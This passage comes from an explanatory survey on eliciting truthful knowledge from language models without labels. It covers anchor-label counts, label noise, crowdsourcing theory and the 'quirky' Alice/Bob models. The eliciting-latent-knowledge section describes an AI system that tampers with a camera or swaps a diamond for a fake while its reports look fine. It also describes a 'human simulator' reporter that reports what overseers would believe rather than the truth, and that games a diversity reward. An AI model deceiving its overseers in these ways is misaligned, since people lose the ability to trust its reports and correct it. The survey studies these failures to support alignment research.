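| The reverse of the truth | Always wrong | Yes, one label is enough |
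| An irrelevant word that appears at random | Wrong half the time | Yes, usually within five labels |
| Only the professor's opinion | No professor, so no better than chance | Yes, usually within a few labels |
| The truth, but the professor's opinion more strongly | Always right | No |
| What people believe | Always right | No |

The fourth row may explain why combined probes helped so little. Suppose a probe scores each claim as $t + 2s$, where $t$ is +1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false, and $s$ is +1 if the professor supports the claim and −1 if he opposes it. The number comparisons have no professor, so $s = 0$ and the probe is always right. On the math problems, the second term always outweighs the first, so the probe follows the professor and is right half the time. Such a probe can have a low CCS loss on the math problems and a perfect score on the number comparisons. A handful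 of golden labels from the math problems would probably reveal the error, which more number comparisons wouldn't do.

Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with Alice, who gives wrong answers only about companies, has the same structure. Success on easy items may still be a good reason to trust a method on hard ones, depending on which features the model has.

### Accuracy against the number of true labels

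No published study seems to have measured ICM's accuracy with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and more golden labels. The closest result is the test with correct, random and wrong starting labels, but it always used the same number of labels, and the search could later change even the correct ones. A proper test would have to keep the golden labels fixed.

Wen and colleagues compared ICM with larger numbers of human labels by training reward models. They fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 pairs of answers labeled by a faster version of ICM. These reward models averaged 69 and 79 percent accuracy on a standard benchmark, ahead of training on 512 human labels by 15.2 and 6 percent. With 5,000 human labels, Haiku was still slightly less accurate than with ICM labels, but Sonnet was more accurate. On two especially hard parts of the benchmark, Sonnet reached 66 percent with human labels,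 while most of the other reward models were near chance.

When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 items, fine-tuning on golden labels improved by about ten points. Their unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve, and some collapsed to between 50 and 55 percent. They suggest that a small training set mainly brings out what the model already knows, whereas a large one teaches it something new. If so, a few anchors can replace thousands of labels only when the goal is to bring out what the model already knows.

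*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats the two sources of information together. The goal is to find the way of answering that will generalize best, given $N$ supervised labels. Fitting the labels alone leads to overfitting, because a language model can fit a few labels in too many ways, so the paper uses coherence, as measured by the pretrained model, to choose among those ways. It describes the coherence search as unsupervised but the whole training pipeline as semi-supervised.

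The clearest figures on label counts come from reinforcement learning on math problems. The model attempts each question several times, and a program rewards the attempts whose final answer matches the known correct one. Unsupervised versions reward the attempts that give the most common answer. This works if the most common answer is usually right. But if five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, training makes that answer even more common.

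*TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses labeled questions to decide which of these majority answers to trust. During training, it tracks how often the model's attempts at each labeled question are correct, and how often its attempts at each unlabeled question agree with the majority answer. It then trains mostly on the unlabeled questions whose agreement curves resemble the average correctness curve for the labeled ones.

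The table shows average accuracy for the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six math benchmarks and on three benchmarks in other subjects.

| True labels | Unlabeled questions | Method | Math | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No further training | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 45,000 | Reward the majority answer | 38.2% | 52.4% |
| 1,000 | 0 | Labels only | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | Labels plus majority answers | 39.2% | 50.2% |
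| 1,000 | 3,000 | TRAPO | 42.6% | 56.1% |
| 4,000 | 0 | Labels only | 43.1% | 56.7% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | TRAPO | 45.6% | 59.7% |
| 45,000 | 0 | Labels only | 45.5% | 57.3% |

Most of the improvement in math, about 19 points, required no labels. Going from 1,000 labels to 4,000 added 3.7 points, and going from 4,000 to 45,000 added only 2.4. The best simple mixture of labeled and unlabeled questions gained only 0.6 points over labels alone. With TRAPO, 4,000 labels did as well on average as 45,000. But TRAPO was behind on two of the six math benchmarks in the paper's own results, so the paper's claim that it wins on *all* benchmarks is too strong.

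The large gain without labels may be partly due to the choice of model. Wen and colleagues note that rewarding *random* answers can raise Qwen models' scores on these benchmarks, but not Llama models' scores, and they attribute the Qwen gains to leaked test data. Yang and colleagues repeated their comparison on a Llama model, where unsupervised training collapsed within tens of steps while TRAPO kept improving. The labels seem to have prevented a collapse rather than oriented a finished partition.

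In another experiment, the 1,000 labeled questions were all from math, and 1,000 unlabeled questions came from other subjects. TRAPO scored 41.0 percent on math and 56.9 percent on the other subjects, each only 0.9 points below training with labels on all 2,000 questions. So labels from one subject can help to filter questions from another. But if the model gradually settles on the same wrong answer, the filter may miss the error, because the model's agreement with the majority rises much as it would for a right answer.

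Newer papers also report needing fewer labels. *GeoMin* (2026) uses labeled questions to learn how the model's correct and incorrect attempts differ, and reports better results with 10 percent of the labels than with full supervision. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) trains a small classifier on a few labeled samples to check the model's reasoning, and reports accuracy comparable to that achieved with 10 to 15 times as many labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) decides which questions are worth labeling, then combines the true labels with the model's own. Ten percent of a large training set can still be thousands of labels. TRAPO's smallest set, 1,000 labels, would almost always be enough to orient a two-class partition, even one with an accuracy of only 0.55.

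## Errors in the anchor labels

The calculations so far for orienting a partition assume that every anchor label is correct. But people make mistakes when they look things up, and cheap labels from crowd workers or small language models contain many errors. Enough extra anchors will make up for random errors, but if the errors recur on the same kind of item, extra anchors may only strengthen a wrong answer.

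### Random mistakes

Suppose that a correctly oriented partition is right about a random statement with probability $a$, and that a labeler is right about it with probability $h$. The anchor votes for the correct orientation if the partition and the labeler are both right. It also does so if both are wrong, because two wrong answers to a true-or-false question agree. If the labeler's mistakes are independent of the partition's, the chance of a correct vote is

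$$q = ah + (1-a)(1-h) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(2a-1)(2h-1).$$

With error-free anchors, this chance was simply $a$. The rest of the calculation stays the same. Among $n$ anchors, the number of correct votes averages $nq$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{nq(1-q)}$, and the vote fails if fewer than half are correct. For a 5 percent failure rate, $nq$ has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above $n/2$, which requires

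$$n \approx 2.7\left(\frac{1}{(2a-1)^2(2h-1)^2} - 1\right).$$

The table gives the number of anchors needed for a failure rate of about 5 percent or less, calculated from exact probabilities where that number is small.

| Partition accuracy | Labeler always right | Right 90% of the time | Right 80% | Right 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 5 | 11 | about 103 |
| 0.712 | about 13 | about 21 | about 39 | about 370 |
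| 0.6 | about 65 | about 103 | about 185 | about 1,690 |

A labeler who is right 80 percent of the time therefore triples the number of anchors needed for a middling partition, and one who is right 60 percent of the time multiplies it by 28. The formula is symmetric in $a$ and $h$, so a good partition with poor labels needs as many anchors as a poor partition with good labels. At $h = 0.5$, the labels give no information about the orientation. Below 0.5, they favor the wrong orientation, and adding more of them makes that error more likely.

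Random mistakes in the anchor labels also make a partition look less accurate than it is. A partition that is 90 percent accurate will agree with anchor labels that are 80 percent accurate about 74 percent of the time. Someone who knows the anchor labels' accuracy $h$ can recover the partition's true accuracy $a$ from the observed agreement $q$, using $a = (q + h - 1)/(2h - 1)$.

### Where the calculation needs independence

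The vote needs independent anchors. Drawing them at random from a large collection makes them independent, even if one labeler always gets the same statements wrong. The labeler's pattern of mistakes then affects only $q$, the chance that each vote is correct.

The formula for $q$ makes a stronger assumption, that the labeler is no more and no less likely to be wrong where the partition is wrong. In general, if $c$ is the share of statements that both get wrong,

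$$q = a + h - 1 + 2c.$$

For a partition with accuracy 0.712 and a labeler with accuracy 0.8, $c$ is about 0.06 if their mistakes are independent, and the vote needs 39 anchors. If the labeler errs only where the partition also errs, $c$ is 0.2, $q$ rises to 0.912, and three anchors are enough. If they never err on the same statement, $q$ falls to 0.512 and the vote needs about 4,700 anchors.

If the labeler has an accuracy of 0.7 and shares no mistakes with the partition, $q$ is 0.412. A large enough vote will then almost certainly give the wrong orientation, even though the partition and the labeler are each at least 70 percent accurate. This can happen whenever $a + h$ is below 1.5.

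Mistakes that the labeler and the partition share help with orientation because the two still agree. They also inflate measured accuracy, because the person checking the labeling marks those answers correct.

### Anchors drawn from a shared misconception

Carelessly chosen anchors can reverse the labeling even when the partition is good and the labelers are right about nearly everything. Suppose a partition is 90 percent accurate on every kind of statement. Suppose also that popular misconceptions make up 5 percent of the collection, and that labelers always get those wrong and everything else right. An anchor then indicates the correct orientation 90 percent of the time if it is an ordinary statement, but only 10 percent of the time if it is a misconception.

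Suppose a team takes 60 percent of its anchors from the misconceptions, perhaps to get interesting questions, and asks ordinary people for the answers. Each vote is then correct with probability $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.42$.

| Anchors | Chance of a wrong orientation, random anchors | Chance of a wrong orientation, 60% from misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 58% |
| 3 | 5% | 62% |
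| 5 | 2% | 65% |
| 25 | under 0.01% | 79% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | 95% |
| 301 | under 0.01% | 99.8% |

With 301 anchors, a typical result is 175 votes for the wrong orientation and 126 for the right one. A fair coin would give at least 175 votes to a given side less than 1 percent of the time, so the team would probably take the result as strong evidence. Collecting more anchors in the same way wouldn't reveal the problem, but checking a few true statements that nobody gets wrong would, because most of them are marked false in the reversed labeling.

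In this example, the vote picks the wrong orientation once more than half of the anchors come from misconceptions. When anchors are drawn at random, 5 percent of them do, so the same labelers orient the partition correctly.

### A reversed labeling and a different labeling

Misconceptions that labelers share can lead them to select the wrong labeling, even if it isn't a reversed one. In the earlier example, a factual labeling and a human-belief labeling differ on 20 of 1,000 statements. Labelers who always give the popular answer are right on 98 percent of the statements, so they will almost never choose a reversed labeling. But a single anchor from the 20 statements where the labelings differ is enough to make them select the human-belief labeling. Ten random anchors include at least one such statement 18 percent of the time, 50 anchors 64 percent, and 150 anchors 95 percent.

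Orientation depends on how often the labels are right across all the items that might serve as anchors, while choosing between candidates depends only on how often they are right on the items where the candidates disagree, however few those are. A labeler can therefore be excellent for orientation but useless for choosing between candidates.

A reversed labeling is also easier to detect, because it marks "Paris is in France" as false and almost anyone would notice. The human-belief labeling gets only 20 statements wrong, but everyone who shares the misconceptions will think it is perfect.

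### How far a small trusted set can go

Theorists have studied what a few trusted labels can do when most of the other data are unreliable. In the *semi-verified* model of Charikar and colleagues, only a share $\alpha$ of the data is genuine. The learner extracts a list of candidate answers from the data, then uses a few verified points to choose among them. In some problems, the learner needs just one verified point and no list.

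Suppose the goal is to fit a vector of weights to items with $d$ measurements each, and the loss on an item depends only on the weighted sum of its measurements. The untrusted data narrow the possible weights down to a small ellipsoid. With one verified point, the learner can then find weights whose average loss exceeds the minimum by at most

$$C\,\frac{(S + t\sigma_q)\,r}{\sqrt\alpha}$$

with probability at least $1 - t^{-q}$. Here $S$ and $\sigma_q$ describe how widely the genuine data vary, $r$ is the largest size allowed for the weights, and $C$ is a constant. The number $q$, which must be at least 2, says how strong an assumption we make about extreme values. Without the untrusted data, $\sqrt d$ would replace $1/\sqrt\alpha$. For 10,000 measurements and a genuine share of one tenth, that is 100 instead of about 3.

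This result is impressive, but it may have little bearing on truth probes. Charikar and colleagues note that their underlying bound is "essentially vacuous" for a simple linear classifier, because giving every item a probability of one half already does about as well as the bound guarantees. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) identifies a related weakness. Earlier methods could only produce lists whose best entry was fairly inaccurate, so the answer selected using the trusted points was inaccurate too.

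In this model, "verified" points must be random draws from the same distribution as the genuine data, so correct labels on hand-picked, clear-cut items don't qualify.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, study a manager who wants to find the best items in a large collection. There are $n$ items and $n$ workers who rate them. A share $\alpha$ of the workers is reliable, and the rest may collude to mislead the manager. The manager can also rate a few items personally. To find the top share $\beta$ of the items, with average quality at most $\varepsilon$ below the true top, it is enough with 99 percent probability to have on the order of

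$$\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4} \text{ ratings per worker} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)}{\beta\varepsilon^2} \text{ ratings by the manager.}$$

Neither number grows with $n$. The method works because reliable workers roughly agree about which items are best. It first fills in each worker's missing ratings by looking for a table in which many workers have similar preferences. The reliable workers should then form a large group with nearly identical preferences. At most $1/\alpha$ separate groups of that size can exist, and the method uses the manager's ratings of random items to choose which one to trust.

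If fewer than half of the workers are reliable, the manager must rate some items. Dishonest workers could mimic the honest ones exactly but with the items shuffled, and the manager couldn't tell from the workers' ratings which group was honest. This is the same kind of symmetry that leaves the sign of a partition undetermined.

The manager does close to the minimum possible amount of work, but each worker does far more. With $\alpha = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, the manager rates about 840 items and each worker rates about 740,000. Steinhardt and colleagues say the workers' number is probably not optimal. The guarantee is currently of practical interest only for huge collections.

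The manager's ratings may be noisy, but the noise must be independent from one rating to the next, and the ratings must be right on average for every item. The theorem defines an item's true quality as the manager's average rating of it, so if the manager has a misconception about some items, the method will reproduce it.

*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) makes use of this dependence on the trusted labels. For example, a company might have a large survey in which each customer judged a few products, with no record of which customers were students. To learn what students think, it hires some to judge a random selection of products. Their answers, combined with the survey, are enough to work out what students think of nearly all the products. If the company had hired pensioners instead, the same survey would have yielded pensioners' opinions.

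The proof considers every group of $r$ products, where $r$ is the number that each customer judged. There are $2^r$ possible patterns of yes-or-no judgements on such a group. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the customers are students and that each of their answers is wrong with probability $p$. If

$$\alpha > \frac{1}{(2-2p)^r},$$

the students' true pattern must turn up more than $1/2^r$ of the time, whatever the other customers say. The patterns can't all be more common than average, so the company can rule out at least one pattern for every group of products. Taken together, these exclusions leave only a limited number of substantially different ways to judge the whole range, and the trusted answers choose among them.

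In the simplest example, only two labelings remain possible, one that marks everything true and one that marks everything false, and one trusted label is enough to choose between them. In general, if each customer makes $r$ judgements, the number of trusted labels needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ is on the order of $\frac1\varepsilon\left(r\log\frac1\varepsilon + \log\frac1\delta\right)$, where $\delta$ is the chance of failure. For $r = 2$ and 5 percent for both error and failure, that is about 180, ignoring constants, regardless of the number of products. The fast algorithm needs more labels. The survey also needs about $n^r$ customers for $n$ products. With 1,000 products and two judgements each, that is about a million customers, more than a quarter of whom must be students. With ten judgements each, it would be enough for one customer in a thousand to be a student, but the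 survey would need about $10^{30}$ customers.

### Control questions in crowdsourcing

Companies that pay crowd workers often include *control questions*, whose answers they already know. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, study how many to use when each worker answers a fixed number of questions $\ell$. Each control question improves the estimate of how the worker errs, but leaves the worker with one fewer question of real interest to answer.

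They study numerical estimates, such as prices. In their simplest model, a worker's answer is the true value plus random noise and a personal bias that is the same for every question. The answers alone aren't enough to determine the biases, because raising every true value by $10 and lowering every bias by $10 would leave the answers unchanged. Without outside information, the whole set of estimates could be shifted up or down, much as a partition can be reversed.

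The best number of control questions depends on how one uses them:

- A *two-stage* method estimates each worker's bias from the control questions alone, then subtracts it from the other answers. With $k$ control questions and $r$ workers per item, the mean squared error is $\frac{\sigma^2}{r}\left(1 + \frac1k\right)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The best $k$ is about $\sqrt\ell$.
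- A *joint* method estimates the biases and the true values together, so it also learns about workers by comparing their answers to the same questions. The best $k$ is then about $\ell/\sqrt{n_t}$, where $n_t$ is the number of items whose values are unknown.

For 100 questions per worker, the exact formula for the two-stage method gives nine control questions. Using only one would increase the mean squared error by about 65 percent. For the joint method, the best number is one when there are 10,000 or more unknown items. That question determines the shift that the other answers leave open, just as a single anchor orients a perfect partition.

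Whether a few labels are enough depends on whether the model is right. When Liu and colleagues simulated workers with biases but analyzed the answers as if there were none, the joint method worked best when nearly half of all questions were controls. Even then, it did worse than the two-stage method.

They also asked 155 students to estimate the prices of 80 household items. All the students tended to guess too low, so averaging more students would not have removed the error. Control questions could correct it because a tendency to guess low on one item carries over to others. A false belief about one drug doesn't carry over to other questions, so a control question about rivers won't reveal it.

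### Trading quantity for quality in language models

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested the same trade-off on language models. In their experiments, the labels train the model instead of only choosing an orientation. Earlier work on *weak-to-strong generalization* had shown that a strong model trained on a weaker model's faulty labels can become more accurate than those labels. Mallen and Belrose asked when it is better to buy fewer, higher-quality labels.

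They used yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks, such as choosing a sensible ending for a story. A small model, Qwen-1.5 with half a billion parameters, supplied the weak labels, and the benchmarks' own answers served as high-quality labels. They priced a high-quality label at one imaginary dollar and, in the main comparison, a weak label at ten cents. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the weak labels and then on the high-quality ones, trying different ways of dividing each budget between the two kinds.

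The table shows the best accuracy for each budget, averaged over three tasks, and the share of weak labels that achieved it. In the last column, each question also came with two solved examples.

| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
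| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

On a small budget, only weak labels are cheap enough to provide enough examples. On a large budget, weak labels are a waste because there is enough money to train the model fully on good ones. In between, a mixture is best. At $257, the best mixture is roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, with about half the money spent on each kind.

At this budget, choosing which items got the good labels raised accuracy slightly, from 77 to 79 percent. Mallen and Belrose chose the items the model was least certain about after the weak training. The quality of the training labels mattered a lot, but the quality of the examples in the prompt hardly mattered, which fits the earlier finding that prompts with random labels often work well.

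Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, 1,024 good labels didn't reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's knowledge, while 256 elicited most of Llama-3 70B's. Ten were enough for GPT-4o-mini to reach 92 percent accuracy. The comparison with GPT-4o-mini isn't quite fair, because the Llama models got a new output layer with random weights, which had to learn from the labels what counted as "Yes". GPT-4o-mini answered with the words "Yes" and "No", so it didn't need labels for that.

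Two features of the design limit how far the results apply to cheap human labels. The small model had learned each task from 8,000 correct labels, which the budget doesn't include. Its mistakes also come from a lack of knowledge, and a larger model may overcome those more easily than a misconception that recurs throughout its own training data. Mallen and Belrose say it is unclear how closely their tasks resemble ones that challenge human experts.

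### Spending a fixed budget

The formula for noisy anchors implies that, for orientation alone, cheap labels with independent mistakes are the better buy when each costs less than about $(2h-1)^2$ times as much as a checked label, where $h$ is the accuracy of the cheap labels. That threshold is 64 percent of the checked label's price when the cheap labels are 90 percent accurate, 36 percent when they are 80 percent accurate, and 4 percent when they are 60 percent accurate. Orienting a partition with accuracy 0.712 takes 13 checked labels, which cost $13 at $1 each, or 39 labels that are 80 percent accurate, which cost $3.90 at ten cents each. Using labels that are 60 percent accurate, also at ten cents each, would cost $37.

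Checked labels and less accurate ones can be combined by giving each vote a weight of $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the probability that the vote favors the correct orientation. For a partition with accuracy 0.9, a checked label gets a weight of 2.2 and an 80 percent accurate one gets 1.05. Three of the less accurate labels can therefore outvote a checked one. The checked label is certainly correct, but the partition may be wrong about that item.

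Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, when the goal is to find the better of two classifiers, it is best to collect one label each for more items instead of taking the majority of several labels for each item. This applies here because a labeling and its reverse are two such classifiers. In the example above, taking the majority of three cheap labels raises their accuracy from 80 to about 90 percent and reduces the number of items from 39 to about 21, but the total number of labels rises from 39 to about 63.

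Labeling the same example more than once makes more sense for training a classifier than for taking a vote. *Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022) added wrong labels to handwritten digits and found that relabeling old examples became more important relative to adding new ones as the noise increased. A classifier can learn individual mistakes, including random ones that would cancel out in a vote total.

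More recent evidence shows that adding training labels makes up for their lower quality only slowly. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), classifiers trained on 1,497 human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher on F1 than classifiers trained on the same number of language-model labels. With 7.6 times as many language-model labels, the gap was still 1.1 to 2.3 points. The whole language-model labeling process cost under $0.70, so many buyers would accept the difference.

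None of these exchange rates apply to systematic errors, because cheap labels that share a misconception can't correct it, however many are bought. Labeling some items both ways can therefore help show whether the cheap labels' mistakes cluster in one topic. Cheap labels are fine for orienting the partition if they come from random or obvious items, but the expensive checks should go to the disagreement set. Suppose establishing the truth of one statement costs $50 and a crowd worker's opinion costs ten cents. In the example with 20 misconceptions among 1,000 statements, spending $50 on 500 random opinions would almost certainly select the human-belief labeling, while spending it on checking one of those 20 statements would select the factual one.

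## Whether anchor labels bring back dependence on human judgement

For some questions nobody can establish the truth at any price, and those are the questions that made safety researchers want unsupervised methods in the first place. If people still have to provide the anchor labels, such a method may be no more independent of human judgement than ordinary training. The argument that it is more independent has four premises:

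1. A program finds the partition without labels.
2. Only a few bits are missing after that.
3. People can supply those bits by labeling items that they judge reliably.
4. The orientation that those labels fix also holds on items that people can't judge.

If all four are true, the finished labeling can be right on questions that people get wrong, even though people chose its sign.

### What people contribute before the first label

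Most experiments don't strictly satisfy the first premise, because researchers also use labels to choose layers, prompts and training settings. They could avoid most of those labels, but human writing is harder to avoid because language models learn from it. Burns called a language model's outputs unsupervised only in a weak sense, because they mostly predict what people would say, which is why CCS reads the activations instead.

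A model that learns from human writing can still learn things the writers didn't know. For example, it could find a regularity in a century of tide tables and harbor logs that nobody who kept them had noticed. In a comment on Burns's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano treated human text as helpful because it ties what a model knows to sentences. He was more worried about systems that never learn from such text, and wanted to know whether methods like CCS would work on programs that play Go.

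People also have to word the question, but they can do that without knowing the answer. For example, anyone can ask whether there is life under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. The first premise is therefore reasonable if it means only that nobody has labeled the items.

### Hundreds of missing bits

Burns expected one to three bits to remain once researchers had listed the truth-like features. A reader of his post described a case in which hundreds would remain. In this case, a model represents each of $d$ unrelated facts along its own direction, with a positive value for the true statement and a negative value for its negation. A probe can give each direction a weight of +1 or −1. Whatever weights it uses, a statement and its negation get opposite scores, so all $2^d$ probes are equally consistent. With 300 facts, picking the right probe takes 300 bits.

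The reader thought this exact arrangement unlikely but expected something similar in real models, which might group facts by who believes them. Another reader replied that the number of features can't grow that fast, because a model has a limited number of parameters. This second reader was counting the separate things that a model computes, whereas the first was counting every direction that passes the consistency test.

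Supplying even 300 bits would be practical if people could label the right items. But if nobody can answer any of the questions in an independent group, people can't orient that group, however many labels they supply for other groups.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates a problem for the third premise with the example of an AI system that operates the machinery of a vault holding a diamond. The system chooses between plans by predicting what the security camera will show, and some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine. But to predict that video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering.

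Christiano and his co-authors want to train an extra component, the *reporter*, that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The obvious way is to start with easy cases. People let a weak AI system run the vault, so that they understand everything that happens, and train the reporter on their own answers. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

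- The *direct translator* converts what the system has worked out into human terms. If the system keeps track of what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* takes only the video and the list of actions, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as the answer.

The human simulator produces the human-belief labeling. The following table shows ten nights in the vault, with the question "Is the real diamond still there?" asked each night. People can tell what happened on the first eight nights. On the last two, the diamond has been replaced with a perfect fake through a plan that nobody can understand.

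| Nights | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator | Translator reversed | Simulator reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5: nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 6–8: an obvious theft | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 9–10: a perfect fake | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correct answers | | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

With four candidates, two bits are missing. A correct label from any of the first eight nights eliminates both reversed candidates and so supplies the sign. The other seven labels add nothing, because the translator and the simulator agree on all of them. In terms of probabilities,

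$$\frac{P(\text{translator}\mid\text{labels})}{P(\text{simulator}\mid\text{labels})} = \frac{P(\text{translator})}{P(\text{simulator})}\times\frac{P(\text{labels}\mid\text{translator})}{P(\text{labels}\mid\text{simulator})},$$

and the last fraction equals 1 for any number of labels from nights that people understand. The odds stay wherever they were before anyone labeled anything. If a jeweler examines the stone after night 9, that one label eliminates the simulator, and together with one easy label it leaves only the direct translator.

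Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Christiano and colleagues point out that if people ever answer wrongly, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies the mistake. If we expect 5 percent of the labels to be random errors, the odds shift towards the simulator by a factor of 0.95/0.05, or 19, for each wrong label that it reproduces and the translator doesn't. Three such labels shift the odds by a factor of nearly 7,000.

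*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a variable *latent* if the people training a system can't observe it, so their feedback can't depend on it directly. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Training may instead produce a system that simulates the evaluation.

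The theorem rules out certainty but doesn't estimate how often training goes wrong. It also covers only strategies that depend on behavior alone, so it doesn't exclude methods that examine activations. The third premise is therefore right about the sign but wrong about the choice between truth and human belief, unless something other than easy labels determines it.

### Ways to break the tie

Burns suggested looking for confident answers to questions that people know they can't answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a similar idea fails. If training rewards reporters for more varied answers, a human simulator can earn the reward by using the system's internal state as a random seed to choose among the possibilities a person would consider. Its answers then vary without being any more truthful.

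This objection seems weaker against Burns's version, because he wanted to compare features that a model already has, and nothing would have trained those features to look confident. The objection would apply in full if someone used the confidence test as a training target.

Another way is to find better-informed labelers. The person who examines the diamond knows more than the person who watches the video, so the examiner's labels can rule out a simulator of the viewer, but not a simulator of the examiner. Better labels eliminate simulators of less informed people and leave one that matches the best-informed labelers so far.

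*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use this sequence. It trains a language model on judgements from a range of evaluators, from poor to good, and tells the model how good each one is. At deployment, the model is supposed to answer as an ideal evaluator would. This again relies on the hope that the model will generalize, here by extending the trend beyond the best evaluator in its training data.

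### From easy questions to hard ones

The fourth premise has the most experimental evidence. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested easy-to-hard generalization on school science, college-level science and mathematics, word problems and trivia. They measured what share of the benefit of hard labels one can get from easy ones:

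$$\frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

All three terms are accuracies on *hard* questions, after training on easy labels, hard labels, or no labels. When the prompt for Llama-2 70B contained eight or ten solved examples, easy examples usually provided 70 to 100 percent of the benefit of hard ones. This share fell as the gap in difficulty grew. For college-level questions, it was 74 percent with eighth-grade examples and 57 percent with third-grade examples.

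Part of this benefit could come from learning the format, which models can do even from prompts with random labels. Hase and colleagues checked this with trivially simple examples in the right format, and found that the examples' difficulty still mattered. They also found that easy labels can be better even when hard ones are available. If 10 percent of the easy labels and 20 percent of the hard ones are wrong, training on the easy ones gives higher accuracy on hard college-level questions.

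Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are much less optimistic. They ranked the questions in six benchmarks by how well thousands of language models had answered them, cut each ranking into ten equal parts, and fine-tuned seven models on one part at a time. Training helped most on questions close in difficulty to the training questions. On the exam collection MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on the next easiest questions but got worse quickly from the middle of the ranking onwards. When the difference in difficulty was large enough, accuracy sometimes fell below its level before fine-tuning.

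Several differences may explain the disagreement:

- **What counts as hard.** Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade. Kordi and colleagues used difficulty for models, and found that it had little to do with difficulty for people.
- **The starting model.** Hase and colleagues mainly used a base model, which has a lot to gain from a few examples. Kordi and colleagues started with models that developers had already trained to follow instructions.
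- **The training method.** Kordi and colleagues used only ordinary fine-tuning. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on 802 easier problems improved accuracy on harder ones with every method tested except ordinary fine-tuning.

For anchor labels, the human measures of difficulty matter more, because labels are scarce on questions that people find hard. An unsupervised method could help with questions that are hard for people but easy for the model. The results of Kordi and colleagues therefore give more reason for caution about fine-tuning than about orientation. Lower accuracy on harder questions doesn't suggest that the meanings of "true" and "false" have swapped.

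Transfer can also fail when difficulty stays the same. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, training on a procedure in one representation gave almost no benefit in another, and sometimes did harm. Easy anchors should therefore, as far as possible, resemble the hard questions in form as well as subject.

### Alice, Bob and a choice that labels can't make

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, came closer to testing the choice between two reporters. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 23 + 45 = 78. In the main test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice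 in the prompt, then applied them to the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt.

Two labelings, the correct answer and whatever the model is about to output, fit every training label here. They differ only when Bob appears, so we can't use the training labels to choose between them, just as we can't use labels from the first eight nights to choose between the two reporters.

The table gives averages over the models and datasets. A probe that closes 0 percent of the gap does no better than one trained on Bob's answers (AUC 0.53). A probe that closes 100 percent does as well on Bob's hard questions as a fully supervised probe does on Alice's (AUC 0.87). The AUC figures for the unsupervised probes are calculated from the share of the gap each one closes.

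| Probe | Training data | Share of the gap closed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% | 0.79 |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% | about 0.71 |
| PCA | Alice's easy questions | 54% | about 0.71 |
| CCS | All questions | 15% | about 0.58 |
| PCA | All questions | 36% | about 0.65 |

Mallen and colleagues trained unsupervised probes on easy questions and fixed their sign with labels from those same questions. That sign still worked well on average for hard questions with a misleading name in the prompt. The probes also followed the truth more than the model's output, although the labels were consistent with both. This is encouraging because it shows that a probe can follow the truth without any labels from questions where the truth and the model's output differ.

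The last two rows count against the first premise. An unsupervised probe is attractive mainly because it can train directly on the hard questions, but doing so made both methods much worse. The sign didn't cause the drop, because in those runs it was set using correct answers to the hard questions. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and PCA benefit from their tendency to find features that don't depend on who is in the prompt, and not directly from being unsupervised.

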